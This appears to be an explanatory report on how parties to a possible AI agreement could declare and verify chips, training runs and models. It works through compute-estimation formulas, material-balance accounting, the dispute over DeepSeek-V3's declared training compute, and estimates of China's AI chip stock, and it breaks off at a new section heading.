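# Initial declarations of AI compute, training runs and models when the parties' estimates differ

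## What an initial declaration is and what it would list for AI

Under an agreement, an initial declaration is a party's first statement of what it holds and has done. Later reports and accusations refer back to it. States have exchanged such declarations for missiles, tanks and nuclear material. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would extend the practice to the specialised chips companies use to build AI models, the large computations that produced those models, and the models themselves. No international agreement yet requires such declarations for AI.

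A treaty that forbids each party to increase its stock of AI chips by more than 10% needs a starting count of each one's stock. A duty to report new computations likewise needs a start date and a list of earlier computations. The party that owns the chips knows roughly how many it has. The others must estimate the number from sales records, company accounts, satellite pictures and intelligence, and their estimates will rarely match the declared figure. The baseline is the starting count that the parties accept for the purposes of the agreement, whether or not they believe it is exact. It can differ from the declaration and from every outside estimate.

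Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect states to declare most of their existing chips when they join a control regime, and detection to find the rest. New chips are easier to follow because a handful of firms make the most advanced ones and an inspectorate could track each chip from the factory. If that tracking works, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

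### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is as stated, and complete if it omits nothing that the agreement covers. Suppose a government declares four data centres with 25,000 chips in each. Inspectors can finish testing correctness by visiting the four addresses and either counting the chips or comparing serial numbers in a random sample of racks with the list. To test completeness, they must satisfy themselves that there is no fifth data centre, without knowing where to look. Each building they search without finding one raises their confidence a little.

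According to its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) once focused its checks on nuclear material at declared facilities. After the discovery of undeclared material in some states that had accepted comprehensive inspection, the agency began in 1993 to rework its methods to also test whether states' declarations were complete. This work led in 1997 to a model protocol that gave inspectors wider access. Even so, the IAEA offers only "credible assurances" and calls absolute assurance impossible.

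*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two tests to AI. Owners and users of large amounts of computing power would declare both what they own and what they do with it. A declaration would be incomplete if the party ran something undeclared on declared chips, or if it owned chips it had not declared. A violator will choose whichever route carries the lowest risk of detection, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check.

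The search for hidden sites is probably the weakest check, and it becomes weaker as sites get smaller. Size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing power of a mixed stock of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure relies on a single open study, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. That result also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could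 hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Three lists

The first list would cover chips and data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a declaration in which each state notifies an international body of the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Chips are physical objects that sit in one place, need power and cooling, and can't be duplicated digitally, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives these as reasons to build verification around computing hardware.

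Who owns a chip and where it went after the sale are matters of record, but the public record is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company, but its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips. Outsiders therefore know far more about who bought the chips than about where they are.

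The second list would cover past and current training runs. A training run is one continuous or staged computation that produces or substantially changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its size is its training compute, the total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it used. Once a run is over, the chips look no different and move on to other work, leaving only records such as job logs, saved intermediate versions of the weights, invoices and electricity bills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would have operators declare the workloads of their chips while inspectors watch. This is possible for future work, but no monitor was present for runs that ended before the agreement began. The second list is also more sensitive than a list of data centres because,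 as Baker and colleagues point out, declarations of use would contain model weights and training methods, the core property of an AI company, whereas a list of data centres is less directly useful to a competitor.

The third list, of models, is the hardest to confirm as complete. A model is a file or set of files that can be copied without changing the original. An inspector can confirm that a declared model exists and run tests on it, but cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Watching somebody delete a model proves only that one copy is gone. Hidden copies are also hard to detect from the chips that run them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so checks on chip use would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

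However, the parties can check the lists against one another. A declared model should come from a declared run, and a declared run should fit on the declared chips in the time available. To make these checks, the parties need a way to measure how much compute a run used.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

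Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments a computer splits text into. For each token, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The token count must include repeats, so training on a collection of 5 trillion tokens three times counts as 15 trillion. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the active parameters. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure ten times too high.

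The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second, which for the H100 is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the invented model used 4,000 H100s for 30 days at 35% utilisation, this method also gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it gives 4.1 × 10²⁴.

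Utilisation is usually the number outsiders lack. Both *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one type of language model into another, assume 40%. *BYOD* also tests this assumption on a model called LLaDA. At 40%, the two formulas together predict 77,519 chip-hours, but LLaDA's developers reported 130,000. The figures would agree if utilisation were 23.9%, which the paper treats as a calibration aid because nobody measured it.

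Developers face the same difficulty with their own models. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, applies the hardware method as the European Union's guidelines describe it. One training stage ran on 128 Nvidia B200 chips for 339,984 seconds, just under four days. At a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and a utilisation of 0.85, that comes to 8.3 × 10²² FLOP. At the 40% utilisation that outsiders assume, it would come to 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. The 0.85 is so far above the usual assumption that the two figures may measure different quantities, the share of time a chip is busy and the share of its peak arithmetic it delivers. For its larger model, the developer reused the utilisation it had measured on the smaller one.

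A single utilisation figure for a whole run can also be misleading. *EngGPT2* (2026), another developer's report, calculates the compute for each phase separately and reaches a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text, took about 235,000 of the roughly 250,000 chip-hours. The later phases used their chips much less fully because they involve small batches and a lot of waiting.

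Number format is another source of error. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is about double its 16-bit peak. The data on training runs behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* don't include the format each developer used. The choice of format also affects the chip list, because an H100-equivalent is a ratio of speeds. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s at 16 bits, based on the peaks given above for the two chips, but the ratio may change in another format.

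The inputs are often missing altogether. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reports chip-hours for only 234 models in Epoch AI's database, or 26%, either taken directly from the entry or derived from other fields.

A harder problem than any of these is deciding which computation belongs to the run. Four kinds of work cause most of the trouble.

- In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, something scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Producing an answer costs about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and developers discard some answers unused. Scoring may happen on other machines: *Thomson* reports 32 additional chips that did nothing else during each such stage. A count based on the tokens the model learned from leaves most of this out.
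- Synthetic data is text that an existing model wrote for the training of a new one. The cost falls on the chips that wrote it, perhaps months earlier and at another company.
- Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The imitator's own run can be cheap when the run behind the stronger model was enormous. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, raises the same question. Thirty of the 234 models in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* build on an earlier model in one of these ways, and for those the count covers only the last phase.
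- Failed runs and trial runs use chip time and leave no model behind. The first formula cannot register them. The second can, if somebody kept the logs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek left its earlier experiments out of the figure it published for its model DeepSeek-V3.

### Balancing the books

Nuclear accountancy has a standard test, the material balance, for whether a set of declarations is consistent. It takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out or was used up, and compares the result with the current stock. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". For separate items, such as fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. For powders and liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement is slightly off.

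Chips are separate items, so inspectors can count them. If a party began with 100,000 chips, bought 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,000, someone must explain the difference of 1,000.

Computing time is more like powder. Compute accounting applies the same balance to it, to check whether the declared workloads account for all the computing time available. Baker and colleagues prefer it to accounting for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for algorithms, which take up too little space to find. But even a small unexplained share leaves room for a large training run. A stock of 114,000 chips offers about a billion chip-hours in a year. If the declared workloads account for nine-tenths of them, the remaining 100 million chip-hours, on H100s at 40% utilisation, would be enough for a run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 200 times the most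 computation that the chips used to train the larger *Thomson* model could have performed at full speed.

### Checking from outside and from inside

A state that doubts a declaration can begin with its national technical means, which are the satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing it uses to check another state without entering its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no consent, but aircraft need access to airspace and a search of electricity records needs the utility's cooperation. The records would also be ambiguous, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence in their six layers of verification but note that third parties find it hard to verify. A government may therefore be quite sure that a declaration is too low but unable to show others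 why.

Going inside a site requires an inspection, and inspections differ in what triggers them. A baseline inspection is an early visit to declared sites to compare the initial declaration with what is there. The IAEA calls these ad hoc inspections, and its inspectors may go wherever the state's initial report indicates that nuclear material is present. Routine inspections follow at agreed points. A special or challenge inspection is a visit that somebody demands because they doubt the declaration, often to an undeclared site. The IAEA can seek one when it considers a state's information and explanations inadequate, but it must consult the state and get its agreement to the additional access. States can therefore obstruct these inspections most easily, even though they matter most for checking that a declaration is complete.

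Managed access makes refusing inspectors access harder to justify, because they accept agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Under the IAEA's rules, those limits must not stop inspectors from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and read serial numbers while the operator keeps screens covered and model weights encrypted.

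### Why two figures differ

When a declared figure and an outside estimate disagree, the cause may be innocent. There are four possibilities, and they call for different remedies.

The parties' estimates may differ because they are using different definitions. One party may count chips that are still in their boxes or that it rents abroad, while the other does not. One may report only the final training run, while the other includes the experiments that preceded it. Both figures can then be right, and inspections will not resolve the difference. The parties have to agree on a definition and count again, which is easy if they do it before anyone has made an accusation.

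The second cause is measurement error. The IAEA publishes the error to expect when closing the material balance at a nuclear facility, which is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% for a separate waste store. Everyone therefore knows in advance roughly which discrepancies are unremarkable. Errors in outside estimates of training runs are closer to the waste store's 25%, or larger. The prediction for LLaDA was 40% below the reported figure, with no sign of bad faith. But a wide tolerance also allows a party that knows the margin to hide something within it.

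Records may also be lost. Companies delete old logs, merge or close, and the only remaining evidence of a failed run from three years ago may be the memory of the engineers who stopped it. The declaring party then doesn't know the true figure either. Another party's records can sometimes supply it. Nuclear accountants compare what the sender says a drum contained with what the recipient measures. Inspectors could similarly check a buyer's declaration against the chip maker's sales ledger, if the maker's government lets them see it.

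The last cause is concealment. The methods the IAEA lists apply to chips with little change. A party can overstate how many chips it has scrapped, omit purchases, install dummies, or borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection. Unique identifiers or simultaneous visits would expose the borrowing. Where the agreement freezes stocks at the declared level, or cuts them by a percentage of it, a party that cheats gains more by declaring too much than too little, because the inflated figure raises its limit and leaves it room to grow.

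Lost records and concealment are the hardest causes for outsiders to tell apart, because both leave the same gap in the accounts and a party with something to hide will naturally claim bad record-keeping. That explanation has to match evidence the party does not control, such as a supplier's shipments or a former employee's testimony, and it becomes less believable each time the party turns inspectors away.

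## DeepSeek-V3: a declared training run that outsiders disputed

Outsiders have already tested one developer's figures in this way. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 and published the inputs to both formulas for training compute, though no agreement required it to. Within weeks, analysts and journalists argued that the true cost was hundreds of times higher.

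### What DeepSeek declared

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to let the model handle longer text, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, but it used its own cluster, so nobody actually paid this amount.

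The report describes some of the trial runs that DeepSeek said it had left out of this total, so outsiders can estimate part of the missing compute. To test two design choices, DeepSeek trained four models with 20.9 billion active parameters on 540 or 578 billion tokens each, and four with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each. The parameter formula gives 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP for these eight runs, or 11% of the main run's compute. This estimate excludes DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit arithmetic on models of similar size and any experiments it did not report.

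The post-training figure also covers less than it appears to. It is 5,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster. Much of the text for this phase came from other models, including an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek also trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and code to generate examples. The cost table does not list the compute used to train or run any of these models.

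### The two formulas compared

The parameter formula needs two of DeepSeek's numbers:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware formula needs the chip-hours and a peak speed. An H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, for which *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed:

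2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was 33%. However, that percentage depends on what one counts.

| Operations counted | Chip-hours counted | Peak speed assumed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter formula (3.3 × 10²⁴) | All phases | 16-bit | 33% |
| Parameter formula (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Pre-training only | 16-bit | 35% |
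| DeepSeek's own count (3.7 × 10²⁴) | Pre-training only | 16-bit | 39% |
| Parameter formula (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Pre-training only | 8-bit, PCIe card | 23% |
| Parameter formula (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Pre-training only | 8-bit, SXM card | 17% |

The 14.8 trillion tokens all belong to pre-training, so 35% is a fairer figure than 33%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the work at 250 billion operations per token, whereas the formula gives 222 billion. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation per token as texts get longer, which helps to explain why the phase that extended the text length took about five times as many chip-hours per token as pre-training.

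The last two rows of the table use 8-bit speeds because DeepSeek did most of its heavy multiplication in an 8-bit format called FP8. It kept attention and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision, so the true maximum speed is between the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. When Epoch AI checked the figures in early 2025, it assumed the H800s were the slower PCIe type and calculated 23%. Zhao and colleagues later described them as the faster SXM type, which lowers the result to 17%.

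Utilisation of a third of the 16-bit peak is plausible for this run. FP8 raises the figure, but the H800's slower connections lower it, because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips and the H800 has less than half the H100's bandwidth to neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thought the utilisation so unremarkable that it was more puzzled by how expensive the run had been.

DeepSeek's reported speed can also be checked against an outside training run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training the same design in FP8 on 1,024 H100s at 368 trillion operations per second per chip. Zhao and colleagues reported 385 or 432 trillion for DeepSeek's cluster, depending on how one counts attention. At 368 trillion, DeepSeek's pre-training would have taken between 2.8 and 3.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's engineers therefore claimed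 a slightly higher speed on chips with slower connections, which is a very good but believable result.

Without the declared chip-hours, outsiders could have said much less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for H800s, and a peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for models trained in FP8. For DeepSeek-V3, those assumptions give a range of 1.7 to 4.0 million chip-hours for pre-training. DeepSeek's figure is well inside that range, but a figure almost 50% higher would also have been inside it.

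DeepSeek may have calculated its chip-hours rather than read them from a log. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. If so, the total may leave out stoppages and restarts. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll the run back, so the omission may be small, but an inspector would want to see the logs.

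### What the quarrel was about

The figure surprised people because other developers had used much more. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million chip-hours on a similar number of tokens, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. This gap follows from the formula, because Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model and its 405 billion parameters are 11 times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active ones. It was still surprising that a model with so few active parameters performed so well. Epoch AI addressed the same objection in a comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B, and attributed the difference to better algorithms.

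The dispute became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. On 31 January, the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis published the main rival account, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which called the $6 million figure wrong. The analysts believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated its spending at about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on operating them.

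The article refers readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market for the details behind these numbers, and gives thinner evidence in its own text. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, and DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips. The article's breakdown includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The other 30,000 or so would presumably be H20s, but the article mentions only orders for those, so some of the 50,000 may not yet have arrived. Patel had already published the 50,000 figure in November 2024, before the V3 report appeared.

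Even if the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, it does not contradict DeepSeek's declaration, because a company with that many chips could supply 2.788 million chip-hours in 56 hours. Patel and colleagues described the $6 million as the chip cost of pre-training, and objected that it left out research and the cost of owning the hardware. They did not claim that the run took longer than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had already said that its figure left out research.

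Much of the press coverage missed this distinction. TechSpot compared the $5.576 million with "true costs" of $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* made the same comparison, and also attributed the $6 million to R1, although DeepSeek had published the figure for V3. Both articles compared the rental value of a single run with the purchase price of hardware that lasts for years, and that DeepSeek shares with a hedge fund and uses for trading, research and serving customers.

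A company's research budget is normally much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. At those ratios, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of spending on research computing. That is several times DeepSeek's headline figure but a small fraction of $1.6 billion.

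DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 gave no compute figure, so the company's published figures could not settle the argument about R1. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had withheld the number because it would reveal more chips than its public account suggested. Epoch AI estimated the main reinforcement-learning phase at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pre-training, and all of R1's additional training at about $1 million. It had to take the number of questions per training step from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and if R1's real number was half as large, the compute was also half as large.

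In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek repeated the figure of 2,048 H800s and gave a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. They wrote that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that because of "policy and regulatory constraints" they had deployed just over two thousand. This supports DeepSeek's account of the run, although it comes from the same company. It does not settle the claim about 50,000 chips, because it describes one network and not all the chips DeepSeek could use.

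### What the check cannot show

The parameter count is the only input that outsiders could confirm for themselves, because DeepSeek published the model's weights and anyone can count them. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts them layer by layer and arrives at 671 billion. Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own statements for the token count and the chip-hours.

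A developer could understate its token count and chip-hours by the same proportion, and the two figures would still agree. If DeepSeek had really trained on 29.6 trillion tokens and used 5.3 million chip-hours, both formulas would give twice as much compute, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%. Outsiders would need other evidence to detect this, such as the date training began, because the larger run would have taken 108 days on 2,048 chips instead of 54.

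Declared training compute also doesn't show whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, because training on a token takes the same compute whoever wrote it. Patel and colleagues alleged that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, though the public part of their article offers no evidence for this. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, later disclosed that DeepSeek and other companies had extracted answers from Claude on a large scale, but this does not show that V3 was trained on such data. As 80,000 Hours reports, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this kind of copying closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as having four times as many chips would. If so, two models with the same declared training compute could differ greatly in what they can do.

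### Open and closed models

DeepSeek-V3 was an easy case because its weights were public and the developer had published the other inputs. Outsiders cannot count the weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos of 2026. If the developer also withholds the token count and chip-hours, outsiders have no reliable inputs for either formula.

Outsiders can instead estimate compute from the cost of a run, but the results are imprecise. Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour along with their 15% to 35% utilisation. On those assumptions, a $100 million run on H800s at 16-bit speed could have used anywhere from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost may also be uncertain. For Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model with too little published information for a precise estimate, Denain and Wu could only place the cost of the final run between $5 million and $51 million, with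 90% confidence.

They regard the lack of reliable spending data as the main obstacle to extending their analysis, and hope that stock-market filings from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic will provide more. Such filings would mostly give company-wide totals. Their own estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 is also a total, covering all the models it released. To estimate the cost of a single run from such a total, outsiders would have to guess how the company divided its chips between research, training and customers. The same information was missing from the argument over DeepSeek's 50,000 chips.

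## China's stock of AI chips: estimates without a declaration

An agreement between governments would need a total for each country. Outsiders estimate China's stock by adding up the AI chips it has bought legally, smuggled in, made itself and rented abroad. They should also subtract the ones it has scrapped. Aqib Zakaria did most of this calculation in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

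| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total range comes from roughly adding up the low ends of the four estimates, then the high ends. This probably makes it too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high at once. Smuggling and renting account for about three quarters of its width.

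Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs for its workloads, and also got 2.8 million. The two didn't compare their work until they had finished. However, Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

China may already have published a total. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second, at the end of 2025. The comment gives no number format. The figure equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the H100's 16-bit speed, close to the 1.8 million total of Zakaria's first three categories, but only 0.8 million at its 8-bit speed. That difference is larger than Zakaria's central estimate for smuggling.

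### Buying, smuggling and making chips

Legal imports are the easiest part of the stock to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Zakaria relies on this data. Most of the legal chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the US export rules of October 2023. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so they make up about half of the legal total in H100-equivalents. The H20 also has unusually fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. If so, a count in H100-equivalents understates what China can do with its H20s.

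Researchers estimate chip smuggling by extrapolating from smugglers who were caught or who talked to journalists. Later estimates build on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Its estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range that Zakaria gives as 17,500 to 780,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations alleging that a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legal supply chains or went missing. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total: servers allegedly diverted by employees of the manufacturer Supermicro, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then assumes that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light,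 a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, though it allows for a range of 10% to 80%. After discounting for false allegations and failed shipments, it estimates that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gives about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than Zakaria's figure, mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer and faster chips.

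A single news story can shift these estimates. When the Supermicro case became public, Zakaria raised his central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The Megaspeed allegation is in effect a failed material balance, because the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

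Outsiders can estimate China's production of AI chips from the number of silicon wafers its factories process. Chipmakers print many copies of a processor, called dies, on each wafer, and the yield is the share of dies that work. Multiplying wafers by dies per wafer and by yield gives an upper limit on output. Actual output may be lower if chipmakers lack enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor in each AI chip.

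Even the number of advanced wafers China can make is in doubt. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if Huawei got all of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the US Congress a much lower figure, citing a press report that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers wanted to increase output from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 (Chan, 2026). SemiAnalysis' forecast is equivalent to 540,000 a year, so the two figures must measure different things, or one of them has the wrong unit.

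Estimates of finished chips also vary, but all of them put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes two million Huawei chips that year, which it calls very aggressive, and still puts Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates a share below 4% for 2026, and says it could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

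Zakaria doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. The oldest chips make little difference, since his estimate would fall by only about 2% if China had already scrapped every A100 it bought legally between 2020 and 2022. Failures among smuggled chips could lower it more, because Nvidia would not service them. He also leaves out pending orders for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that US rules of January 2026 could allow up to two million H200 sales to China, which would roughly double the stock inside the country. Beijing has so far blocked H200 imports at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

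### Chips that one country owns, another hosts and a third rents

Rented computing is the largest category and the least certain. Zakaria estimates it by adding up the known data centres that serve Chinese companies abroad, then applying a multiplier to account for unknown ones. The main known site is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American cloud companies wouldn't tell him how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

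In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for its model Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. A reprint of the same article, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), quotes Kratsios as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's model Fable. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

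Kratsios made two claims about chips, which a declaration would have to treat differently. Servers that Moonshot acquired would belong on a list of Chinese property, wherever they are, but chips it only used in Thailand may belong to someone else. The quoted statement gives no number of chips, so nobody could compare it with a declared total.

It was also unclear whether renting broke the law. In April 2026, Epoch AI said it was generally permitted under US export controls. In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its rules had forbidden the practice since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies, because the 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing.

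At least three parties could declare the chips in such a data centre: the owner, who has the purchase records; the host country, which controls access to the building and can let inspectors in; and the tenant, who knows what the chips computed. If all three declare them, the world total will count them three times, and if each leaves it to the others, they won't be counted at all. On Zakaria's figures, China's stock is 1.8 million chips counting by location, or 2.8 million if rented ones are included. Counting by owner would give another figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use, so a list of owners would omit much of what an AI agreement is meant to cover.

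The most workable arrangement is probably for the host country to declare the chips, with serial numbers and the names of the owner and main tenants, and for the tenant's government to declare the training runs. Inspectors could then match the two declarations. This works only if the host has joined the agreement. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not bind Thailand, so the tenant's government would have to report the rented chips, and the owner's records would be the main check on that report.

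In November 2026, the United States issued controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the full power of about 750 H100s. By comparison, Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot was in talks to rent clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe.

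The rule attributes rented computing to the country where the tenant's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres and covers chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

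If companies comply, the US government would collect much of the information that Zakaria had to guess. It would still miss tenants who stay below the limit at several unlinked sites, and data centres that hide who their customers are. China would also have no particular reason to accept American records as a count of its own computing.

### What could narrow the range

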